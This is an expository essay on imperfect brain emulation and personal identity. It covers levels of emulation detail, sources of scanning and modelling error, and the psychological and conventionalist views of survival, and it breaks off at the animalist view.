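# Personal identity and value continuity under imperfect brain emulation

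## What brain emulation is and how it can fall short

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain. The usual proposal, popularly known as mind uploading, is to record a brain's structure in very fine detail, build a software model from the record, and run it in a simulated or robotic body. Neuroscientists would like to use such models to study memory and perception, clinicians would like to test treatments on them, and some people hope to outlive their bodies in one. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Any emulation will contain errors and omissions, and these bear on whether it would be the original person.

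Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The workshop set aside identity and ethics, so the roadmap mostly covers engineering.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation matches a system's outputs. An emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causal workings behind them, at a chosen level of detail.

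Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a brain at time $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output. The brain changes by some rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model with its own rule $F$ simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also has $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states so that numbers in a computer can stand in for voltages in a cell.

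Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference grows until the model and the brain behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then does something the original might have done, so ordering tea on a morning when the original would have ordered coffee is not by itself a sign of a fault.

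*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

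Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. In 2026 the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated nematode worm's nervous system, about 300 neurons, to a simulated fruit fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, to train the combination to walk, and it did. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Benjamin Cowley, a scientist outside the team, on the control experiment needed, which is to wire the neurons at random and see whether the body still walks.

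### How much detail, and success at what?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. At level 1 a program represents whole mental functions, and at level 2 each brain region is a single unit. Level 4 represents spiking neurons and their synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Level 5 adds the ion channels and electric currents of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Finer levels add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants favoured levels 4 to 6, though two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

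Stopping at level 5 is safe only if a summary can capture how the finer levels affect the coarser ones, a property the roadmap calls scale separation. Lasers have this property, so physicists can model the beam accurately without following each atom. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks it, nobody can predict the large eddies without computing the small ones. Whether the brain has scale separation, and at what level, is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible without it.

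They also set out a ladder of success criteria, which climbs from an inventory of parts towards a particular person.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined into one map |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking |
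| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job; at the limit, passing for the original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
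| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original mind, as the same person or a surviving successor |

Level 5 is less demanding than it looks. It requires only that an emulation resemble the original brain more closely than any other and have most of its memories, so an emulation could reach it with a good deal wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom leave levels 6a to 6c largely unexamined, and they say it is not obvious how far success at the lower levels would guarantee them. They do note that even a one-to-one physical copy of the brain might fall short of 6c.

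### Routes to an emulation

Scan-and-copy is the route most researchers have in mind. In the destructive form, a laboratory fixes or freezes a brain, cuts it into very thin sections and images each one. Software then traces the neurons, finds the synapses and assembles the model. The brain may have spent decades in storage before it is scanned. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, discuss emulation as a possible way to revive people whose brains were preserved at death, and they report that many in their field deny it would count as revival.

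A non-destructive scan would leave the original person alive alongside the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method that could work even in principle, and that it was probably ruled out too, because the drift of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres. The workshop estimated that an emulation needs a resolution of 5 nanometres in the finest directions, which is more than a thousand times sharper.

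Gradual replacement swaps the parts of a working brain for artificial ones, a few at a time. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version in which a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place, and moves on to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this method will come first. The device would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it while the brain was working, and anyone with that technology could already scan a brain by taking it apart.

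The last route, reconstruction from records, needs no brain. It would use video, writings, medical data and the testimony of friends. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has at least $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths, while a recording of everything a person sees and does over a lifetime comes to less than $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits. That is fewer than two bits per synapse, with nothing left over to specify which neurons the synapse joins. Chalmers is more hopeful, because all human brains share a structure and a superintelligent AI could exploit those constraints, particularly if the records included detailed brain scans. But the shared structure does little to distinguish one person's brain from another's, and without detailed scans the method has the same problem as the diary.

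### Four sources of error

**Missed and false synapses.** A connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them, is too large for people to check in full, so researchers estimate its error rate from samples. The fruit-fly brain mapped in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) has around 130 million synapses. People proofread the tracing of its neurons, but software detected the synapses. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), experts marked every synaptic link in sixteen small blocks of fly tissue without seeing the software's results, then counted the links it had missed and those it had wrongly added.

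Software that detects synapses is measured by its recall, the share of real synapses it finds, and its precision, the share of its finds that are real. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) reports a check of about 86,000 connections across 1,735 fly neurons, which found a median precision of 88%. So in a typical neuron, roughly one recorded connection in eight was false or belonged to another cell. The worst case had a precision of 12%, and the team corrected the few worst by hand. Missed synapses may do more harm to a person than false ones. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) point to signs of missed synapses in the map of a fly larva's brain. They argue that if synapses store memories, the same mistake in a human emulation could show up as amnesia.

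A scan's error rate also depends on whether we count synapses or connections between neurons, because several synapses often join the same two neurons. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* (2017) reports an average of 4.3 synapses per connection for local excitatory connections in the cortex. If a scan has a 5% chance of missing each synapse, independently of the rest, it will miss all of a four-synapse connection about six times in a million, but a single-synapse connection one time in twenty.

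**Mechanisms left out.** A model can have the right wiring and still lack other mechanisms that shape how a brain works. These include plasticity (the lasting changes in connections by which a brain learns), neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond), and glia (non-neuronal brain cells that can excite or inhibit nearby neurons). In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal state are largely missing. A real fly's reaction to sugar, for example, depends on whether it is hungry, full or about to lay eggs. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

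Judging which omissions would be fatal is partly guesswork. Sandberg and Bostrom informally rated short-term synaptic adaptation and undiscovered neuromodulators "very likely" to be necessary, the growth and remodelling of neurons "somewhat likely", and glia "possible". What can be left out also depends on how long the emulation has to run. They thought a modeller could probably ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation meant to last a few days, with no real long-term memory.

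Electron microscopy shows where synapses are but reveals little about the receptors, transmitters and ion channels that determine how strongly they act, so a modeller may have to fill in averages. A scan of the brain alone would also omit the spinal cord. One shortcut that Sandberg and Bostrom consider is to scan a single cord and attach its emulation to everyone's emulated brain. But spinal neurons learn, so another person's cord would not fit. The two guess that the cord might adapt over months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. If every value were an average, nothing specific to the individual would remain, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count a model based only on data about the species as a true emulation.

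The alternative to averaging is to fit a model to each person. An international team has built nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains", one for each person scanned, according to *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Each twin consists of 90 brain regions, and the team tuned its parameters until its simulated scanner signal matched the person's resting signal as closely as possible. These models are specific to each person but very coarse. A fit of this kind also may not be unique. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of brain activity often don't determine a model's parameters, even when the recordings come from single neurons.

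**Numerical shortcuts.** A computer advances a model in time steps. Linssen and Koene note that if the steps are too long, the model's neurons can begin to fire in unison, an artefact that fades as the steps shrink. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so there is always a reason to use longer steps. Eon's fly exchanges signals between its brain and body every 15 milliseconds, which the company thinks may be too slow for some behaviours.

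Numerical precision involves a similar trade-off. Storing a synaptic strength in 8 bits allows only 256 values, but $10^{14}$ synapses then need 100 terabytes of memory instead of the 800 needed with ordinary 64-bit numbers. Rounding should do no harm as long as the error stays below the brain's own noise. Numerical error is also the easiest of the four to catch, because a modeller can rerun the same model with finer settings and compare the results, though rerunning can't recover a synapse that the scan missed.

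### Ada and her four emulations

Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a woman named Ada and makes four emulations from the record.

- **A** lacks a random 5% of her synapses.
- **B** has all her wiring but no plasticity.
- **C** has population averages in place of her own synaptic strengths.
- **D** keeps her memories but has altered values.

These cases are stipulated. Nobody has made anything like them, and real faults would hardly be this tidy. A's losses are random, for instance, whereas errors in real connectomes affect some cells much more than others. A, B and C each specify a fault in the machinery but not its effect on Ada's mind, while D specifies a change in her mind but not its cause. It is simplest to consider each of the four as if it were the only one running.

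How faithful each emulation is depends on what is measured. If the measure is the share of synapses preserved, A scores 95% and B scores 100%. C also scores 100%, because it changes only how strongly neurons are connected, yet it has lost every synaptic strength that was Ada's own. If the measure is the capacity to learn, B scores zero. One could average the scores, but the right weights depend on what one wants to know. An employer who needs Ada's skills for an afternoon can overlook B's inability to learn, but her daughter can't.

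Researchers who try to measure fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the original, have ended up with profiles rather than a single score. Zanichelli and colleagues rate existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten separate dimensions, and no model scores highly on all of them. They assess faithfulness separately from their criteria for a minimal brain emulation, which determine only whether a model is a candidate. Linssen and Koene propose comparing the original and the emulation on a battery of tests, and they doubt that the resulting profile can be reduced to a single index. The tests would measure how alike the two are, not how well the emulation performs, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. A useful profile for a person would cover at least wiring, activity, memory, character and preferences.

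### Likeness, identity and what is at stake

Even a perfect profile would leave open whether the emulation is the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has all the same qualities and the same kind of conscious states, but it isn't him. He would survive if the twin were killed, and he would die if he were killed, even if the twin lived on. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. The twin is only qualitatively identical to Chalmers, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom could doubt that a perfect physical copy would reach level 6c.

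Someone can also remain the same person without staying similar. Ada at eighty is very unlike Ada at eight, in body and in mind, yet nearly everyone would say she is the same person. So an emulation's flaws do not by themselves show that she is gone. Chalmers reasons about uploads that are functional isomorphs, systems whose parts play exactly the same causal roles as the parts of the original. None of Ada's four emulations meets that standard, so whether arguments about perfect copies also apply to damaged ones has to be worked out case by case.

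Three questions about each of them need separate answers:

1. Is it the same person as Ada?
2. Does it want what Ada wanted?
3. What is it owed?

The first two questions can have different answers in D's case. If identity depends on memory, D may well be Ada, yet D might sell the house she meant to leave to her sister. The first and third questions can also have different answers, as in Chalmers's example of Dave, who has his brain uploaded and walks away unharmed. Chalmers thinks the upload, DigiDave, "presumably has some rights", but he also finds it natural that Dave's possessions and friends should stay with the biological Dave. DigiDave could then have a claim not to suffer or be switched off, simply because of what he is, without having any claim to Dave's bank account.

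## The view that survival depends on psychological continuity

Of the main views of personal identity, the psychological view gives an emulation the best chance of being the original person. It holds that a person survives as long as enough of her mental life continues, even if not in the same brain. An emulation that remembers Ada's childhood, holds her beliefs and carries out her plans could therefore be Ada. But it is hard to say how much of her mental life must continue.

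### Locke's prince and Reid's officer

John Locke (1694), in *Of Identity and Diversity*, gave the view its classic form. He distinguished between a substance, a man (a living human animal) and a person, which people often don't separate in ordinary speech. He defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times. On his account, consciousness unites a person over time, so she has existed for exactly as far back as her consciousness of past actions extends.

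Locke imagines that the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, taking with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. The neighbours would see the same old cobbler, and Locke agrees that he would be the same man. But he would be the same person as the prince, responsible only for what the prince had done. Responsibility was central for Locke, who called "person" a "forensic term", a word for assigning actions to whoever deserves the reward or punishment.

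Locke did not know whether consciousness could pass from one thinking substance to another, but he argued that if it could, two substances might make up one person. A defender of emulation needs little more than that conditional, with a computer as the new substance. Locke also saw a danger that a mind might receive the consciousness of a deed it never did and then suffer for it. He trusted the goodness of God to prevent this, but people who run a brain scanner cannot guarantee that it won't happen.

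The view attracts people because little would be left of us without our psychology. Parfit (1982) pointed out that if we kept our identity but lost every connection of memory and intention, we could not act, plan or even think. An enduring soul would not help much, since souls might pass a set of memories from one to the next without anyone noticing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) takes this to show that experience gives us no reason to believe in such souls. He illustrates survival with a teletransporter, which records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and has a machine on Mars build an exact replica from new matter. The replica wakes with the traveller's memories and even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. This is scan-and-copy with a biological copy instead of software, and Parfit thinks it about as good as ordinary survival.

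Locke's own version contains a contradiction, which the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid showed with a story in *Memory*. An officer was beaten at school for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard in his first battle, and became a general late in life. When he captured the standard, he remembered the beating. As a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so the general is the boy. But the general doesn't remember the beating, so by the same test he is not the boy.

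The usual repair is to let a chain of overlapping memories preserve identity. The general need not remember the beating, as long as he remembers being someone who remembered it. A modern editor of Reid suggests that Locke may have taken this for granted, since the transitivity of identity is elementary logic. That seems generous, because Locke also wrote that an action he could no longer recollect would be no more his than a stranger's.

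Reid had another objection, which the repair does not answer. Remembering a deed may be good evidence that someone did it, but it can't be what makes her the person who did it. Bishop Butler had similarly argued that memory presupposes identity and so cannot explain it. We can remember only our own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes that the person remembering the experience is the one who had it.

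Parfit answers by defining a broader notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right kind of way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, yet she seems to remember a flash of lightning over the church of San Giorgio in Venice. Paul saw that flash and has kept the newspaper that reported it, so Jane can know that her quasi-memory of his experience is accurate without supposing that she is Paul. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past. The notion is also useful for emulations, because two people can agree that an emulation quasi-remembers Ada's wedding while disagreeing about whether it is Ada.

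### Connectedness and continuity

Having one quasi-memory of Paul's experiences doesn't make Jane Paul. A criterion of identity has to include many links, and more kinds of link than memory. Parfit's direct psychological connections include those between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between having a belief, desire or trait and still having it later. These connections are between states of mind, so counting them is different from counting synapses.

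Psychological connectedness is the holding of such direct connections, and it comes in degrees. Parfit doubts that anyone can say precisely how many are enough for strong connectedness, but he proposes a number that he considers clearly enough. Let $N$ be the number of direct connections that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if at least $N/2$ direct connections hold between them. He leaves open whether 49% of $N$ would be too few.

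Strong connectedness can't be identity, for the reason that sank Locke's version. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, who was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back, but he isn't strongly connected to himself twenty years ago. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, and chains do add up: if one chain runs from the boy to the officer and another from the officer to the general, a single chain runs from the boy to the general. Parfit's Psychological Criterion therefore makes a later person the same as an earlier one if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. (The last condition deals with fission, in which one person has two equally good successors.)

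### What kind of cause?

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the criterion. The Narrow version requires continuity to have its normal cause, the Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause.

He illustrates the Narrow version with a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. A companion who shouted something just before the fall later tells him what it was. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, and he did hear it. But people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from the conversation and is not a real memory. The normal cause of memory includes the continued existence of the brain, so on the Narrow version no scan-and-copy emulation could be Ada, however perfect it was.

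Parfit thinks we need not choose among the versions. He gives the example of an artificial eye that sends the brain the same signals as a natural eye. We might refuse to call the result seeing because it has the wrong cause, but it would be just as good. Likewise, if an unusual cause prevents psychological continuity from counting as identity, that continuity may still give us everything we wanted from identity. He thinks what matters is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with any cause, which he calls Relation R.

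This is persuasive for a perfect replica, but with a flawed one more depends on the cause. Suppose a modeller can't read a third of Ada's synaptic strengths and fills in population averages. A few of those averages will happen to be close to her real values, so some of her traits may come out right by luck. Even on the Widest version, a trait that rests wholly on averages resembles hers without continuing it, because that version relaxes only the kind of cause required. Parfit's definition of quasi-memory still requires that the apparent memory depend on the original experience, and an average would have been the same whatever Ada had lived through.

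So the Wide and Widest versions imply the same thing about such an emulation. Only connections that depend on Ada's own data count, not those filled in from averages, and the emulation is Ada if enough of the connections that count remain. The two versions differ when the result depends on data about Ada but the process is unreliable. If a scanner scrambled nearly every brain it read but happened to read Ada's correctly, she would have survived according to the Widest version but not the Wide version.

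### Copies of copies

Psychological continuity can hold between an original and a copy that share few psychological connections. Suppose that each copying loses a random 10% of the connections that remain, so that every link in the chain is far above Parfit's threshold. The second copy keeps $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the original's connections, the sixth keeps 53%, the seventh keeps $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$, and the twenty-second keeps less than 10%. An unbroken chain still runs from the original to every copy, so on the Wide version all of them may be the same person.

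Better copying postpones the result without preventing it:

| Share kept at each copying | First copy to fall below half | Share of the original it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69th | 49.98% |
| 95% | 14th | 48.8% |
| 90% | 7th | 47.8% |
| 75% | 3rd | 42.2% |
| 50% | 2nd | 25% |

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. One is that each copy lives long enough to replace what it lost with new memories, beliefs and habits. This matters because Parfit's threshold is half the number of direct connections that normally hold from one day to the next, not half of whatever the previous copy had. If nothing replaced the losses, the sixth copy would have only 53% of a full mental life to pass on, its link to the seventh would fall to 48%, and continuity would fall below the threshold at the same step as connectedness.

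The other assumption is that the losses are random. If a scanner cannot detect one kind of receptor, the first copy loses whatever depends on that receptor and later copies lose nothing more of that kind, so the seventh copy would still keep 90%. Duplicating a finished digital file need not lose anything. The decay occurs in processes that introduce new errors each time, such as repeatedly rebuilding an emulation in different formats.

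Ordinary ageing also produces continuity without much connectedness, as it did for Reid's general. It differs from repeated bad copying mostly in pace and cause. People lose connections over decades, often because they have learned something or changed their minds, but seven bad copyings could remove as many in an afternoon. Parfit considers connectedness the more important relation, in theory and in practice. If he is right, the seventh copy could be the original person and still preserve less than half of what makes survival worth having. Someone deciding whether to let a laboratory copy her repeatedly should ask about the total loss as well as the loss at each step.

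All of this assumes that connections can be counted, which is doubtful. Suppose Ada has only sixty memories of one summer and forty beliefs, and an emulation keeps the beliefs but loses the memories. It has kept 40% of her connections. But if we group the sixty memories into ten episodes, the same emulation has kept forty connections out of fifty, or 80%, which puts it well above the threshold instead of below it, even though nothing about the emulation has changed.

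It is also not obvious that every connection should have equal weight. Ada's belief that fire burns, which everybody shares, seems to contribute less to her survival than her love for her sister. *Rational Transitions and Personal Identity* (2021), an essay in a student philosophy journal at UCLA, argues that connections involving a person's values should weigh more than the rest. Any such weighting requires a judgement about what is central to a person, so the figure of 48% depends on how the connections are counted. The argument about chains still holds, because under any fixed weighting a series of small random losses can add up to a large one.

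### From Parfit to Greta Garbo

The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that survival requires psychological continuity. In Parfit's retelling of his example, a surgeon tells a prisoner that an operation will be painful throughout. During it, the surgeon will wipe the prisoner's memories, then give him false memories of being Napoleon, and finally give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain, since it seems that he will be the one who feels it, whatever happens to his psychology.

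Parfit replies by turning the single case into a range of cases. If the surgeon changes only a few memories, the prisoner plainly survives, and it is hard to believe that losing a few more could make the difference between life and death. If we repeat that step often enough, we conclude that the prisoner survives the loss of every memory. But the same reasoning applies to the body. If the surgeon replaces a few cells with exact duplicates, then a few more, and so on, it seems that physical continuity isn't needed either.

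The Combined Spectrum combines the two ranges. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to Parfit. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with cells that are not duplicates, and the man who wakes up has lost some memories, has some apparent memories of the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and enjoys acting. In each further case, they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is more like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, as she was at thirty, from new matter. That woman is certainly not Parfit, so we can no longer say that he survives in every case.

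One response is that there is a sharp line, so that with one cell fewer Parfit wakes up and with one cell more he is dead. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because neighbouring cases differ only trivially and no experiment could find the line. Asking the people who wake up would reveal only who they think they are. He concedes that if brain damage always left people's psychology intact up to some point and then replaced it completely, we would have reason to believe in a soul that is either present or absent, but in fact partial damage has partial effects.

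Parfit himself prefers to say that identity is indeterminate in the middle of the range. He compares a club that stops meeting and years later starts again, with some of its old members and the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover whether it is the same club, there may be no answer, even though nobody is missing any information about what happened. Parfit calls such questions empty. Someone who knew every physical and psychological fact about a middle case would likewise know everything, even if she couldn't say whether Parfit was alive.

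Most people resist this idea when the case is their own. The course notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) give an argument for resisting it. Suppose it is indeterminate whether I am the same person as Q, who is looking at a white room. Then it is indeterminate whether I see a white room. But that can't be indeterminate, so my identity can't be either. The weak point is the last premise. Somebody definitely sees the room, and the experience is as vivid as any other, but it is indeterminate whether "I", as I use the word before the operation, applies to the person having it. This is still unsettling, though much less strange than an experience that only half exists.

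The remaining response is that survival comes in degrees. Parfit (1973) wrote that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, while "in its nature it has degrees". In *Surviving, to Some Degree*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2020) argue from patterns in people's practical concern that being the same person is a matter of degree. On this view, the question "is this Ada?" has an answer, such as "largely" or "barely", whereas it may have none if identity is indeterminate.

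Speaks (2006), in *Thomas Reid on personal identity*, lists among Reid's objections to psychological theories the claim that personal identity has no degrees. Numerical identity doesn't have degrees, so anyone who believes in partial survival must say that survival is some other relation, perhaps one between stages of a life. They must also account for pain, because the agony of an emulation that is 60% Ada wouldn't be 60% as bad. The best reply is that Ada's partial relation to the sufferer weakens her self-interested reason to fear the pain, but doesn't lessen the pain or anyone's ordinary reason to prevent it.

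The degree view has a practical advantage for damaged emulations because it lets us report a gradual loss as gradual, whereas a yes-or-no criterion would treat 51% and 99% alike. However, it requires us to give up the idea that survival is numerical identity. Parfit went some way in that direction when he concluded that identity is not what matters.

### Does practice draw the line?

Lawyers and families will eventually have to settle the question, for example to decide whether an emulation inherits a house. Parfit allows that we could stipulate a line somewhere in the spectrum, but he thinks it would be arbitrary and could not justify treating one side as life and the other as death. Conventionalists about personal identity give our practices a larger role in determining who survives.

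Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, compare persons with nations. A nation requires land, people, and certain behavior, such as respecting borders and obeying laws. On their account, a person requires a conscious being and practices directed at its past and future, such as planning, anticipating, taking credit and accepting blame. We rarely notice these practices because most of them are settled. Everybody agrees that Ada survives the night if the woman who wakes tomorrow is physically and psychologically continuous with her. Emulation separates the two kinds of continuity, and existing conventions don't settle whether she would survive it. If people came to anticipate the experiences of their psychological successors, they would survive teletransportation but not a massive psychological upheaval.

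If a convention keeps us alive, it seems that a change of convention could kill us. In *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, Trenton Merricks asks who honestly fears such "death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that this could happen but argue that it is less alarming than it sounds. A decree that brown-haired people are no longer persons would not stop those people from making plans or hoping for things, and some of these practices may be hard-wired. On their view, a being would cease to be a person only if it had lost all concern for its own future.

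Merricks also argues that a conscious, fully developed human organism is enough for the existence of a being like us. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller answer that an organism with no plans and no concern for itself would resemble us in some ways but not in the way that matters. This seems too quick, because a patient so depressed that she has stopped caring what happens to her tomorrow still appears to be someone, and the same person her doctor saw last week. They have a better answer to the objection that their view is circular because the conventions needed to make persons must themselves be made by persons. Rudimentary forms of these practices can exist before there are any persons, as when squirrels store nuts for the winter, so persons and conventions could have developed together.

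A milder conventionalism avoids much of the trouble. Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, holds that what a thing can survive does not depend on our minds, and that convention determines only which thing we refer to when we say "I". On this view, no society could make an emulation continue something that had ended. It could only use the name "Ada" for something that ends with the brain or for something that goes on in the computer.

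Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, apply the social view directly to emulation, using the Dalai Lama as their model. Tibetan Buddhists identify a child as the reincarnation of the last Dalai Lama, partly by asking him to recognise his predecessor's possessions and friends. The predecessor's disciples then raise him on the old stories and teachings until he sees himself as continuing the line. Bamford and Danaher do not share the religious belief, but they use the case to show that a society can sustain one identity across two bodies in two ways. Upbringing causes the child to see himself as he does, and collective belief makes up his public role, much as it makes someone prime minister.

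Part of what we call a person's identity is evidently stored in other people's minds. When amnesia cut Scott Bolzan off from his memories, he took up his old identity again with a great deal of help from the people around him. Benjaman Kyle, who also had amnesia, had no such people and had to make a new identity.

Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to take the social account. In a footnote, Bamford holds that there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only beliefs about it. Danaher thinks the account may miss something important, and gives the example of a hermit who has lived alone since birth but would surely have some identity, even if a poor one.

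Danaher's caution is justified. The paper lists what would make a transfer credible to others, including plenty of information from the original, a lifelike body, no long gap, and gradual change. Most of these concern appearances, and a simulation could satisfy many of them. A chatbot trained on Ada's diary and installed in a convincing robot might win over her friends within a week, while a faithful emulation switched on a century later, after everyone who knew her had died, might convince nobody. If peers' willingness to believe were the whole test, it would then accept the chatbot as Ada and reject the emulation. Practice can reasonably settle who holds Ada's job or bank account, and which description to use when the facts leave a real gap, as they do in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, but it can't create a causal link to Ada's life where none exists.

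### Emulations A and C

Emulation A lacks a random 5% of Ada's synapses. On the Narrow version, A is not Ada, because her brain does not continue. On the Wide version, the scan counts as a reliable cause, so A is Ada if it wakes up with most of her memories, beliefs and traits. A would fall below the threshold only if losing the synapses removed more than about half of her direct psychological connections. That could happen if the damage spread, for instance by making the whole network unstable.

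A passes easily, but so would an emulation that had lost 45% of Ada's connections, though her sister might hesitate to say that Ada had come home. The degree view is more informative because it puts A near the top of the scale and the more damaged emulation not far above the middle. If a laboratory made each new emulation by scanning the previous one with the same fault, and psychological loss happened to match synaptic loss, the fourteenth in the series would fall below half.

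Emulation C has Ada's wiring, with population averages in place of all her synaptic strengths. Replacing the strengths in a perfect emulation with averages, a few at a time, would produce a series like Parfit's Combined Spectrum, with C at the far end. Parfit's series leads from him to someone like Garbo, but this one does not lead to another particular person. If Ada's memories and character depend mainly on the strengths, C has very few psychological connections to her and is someone new on every version of the criterion. If the wiring by itself carries a good part of her character, C might be a case of slight survival, or one with no definite answer.

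Ada's family could try to close the gap by telling C the stories that Ada used to tell them, as the disciples do with the young Dalai Lama, until C seemed to remember her wedding. Those apparent memories would depend causally on Ada's experiences, through her stories, so the Widest version would count them as connections to her. This is a better reason to reject the Widest version than to believe that Ada has survived.

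## The view that an emulation is only a copy

Most philosophers who take a side think uploading would kill the person. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers took part. The question on uploading was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 1,000 people answered it, and almost twice as many chose "death" as "survival".

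The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, had no question on uploading, but it had one on teletransportation: "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Bourget and Chalmers sent the survey to 1,972 members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and received 931 replies (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014).

| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
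|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 2009, 99 departments | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter | 2020, similar departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter | 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The top two rows include people who skipped the question under "other", while the bottom two leave them out, so a row can be compared directly only with the other row in its pair. Opinion on teletransportation hardly changed in eleven years. Uploading is clearly less popular than teletransportation.

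This seems odd at first, because the psychological view was also the most popular view of personal identity in 2020. It was supported by 44%, compared with 19% for the biological view (we are organisms or brains) and 15% for the further-fact view (identity is something beyond both body and psychology). Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain some of the "death" answers, since a philosopher who thinks no computer can have a mind will answer "death" whatever she believes about memory and character. Only 39% of respondents accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. Belief in conscious AI and belief in the psychological view each correlated with answering "survival" at 0.36.

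Consciousness can't be the whole explanation, though, because few people doubt that a teletransported traveller's new living brain would be conscious. Chalmers reports that the 2009 answers on teletransportation varied with people's views of identity. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%. Supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%, and supporters of the further-fact view favoured death by 47% to 33%.

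### Organisms and brains

The simplest reason to answer "death" is that we are animals. Eric Olson, who defended this view in *The Human Animal* (1997), argues that a human animal with a healthy brain is sitting in your chair, so it is hard to deny that it is thinking. You are thinking there too. If you are not that animal, the chair holds two thinkers with exactly the same thoughts, and you cannot know which one you are. It is much simpler to accept that you are the animal.

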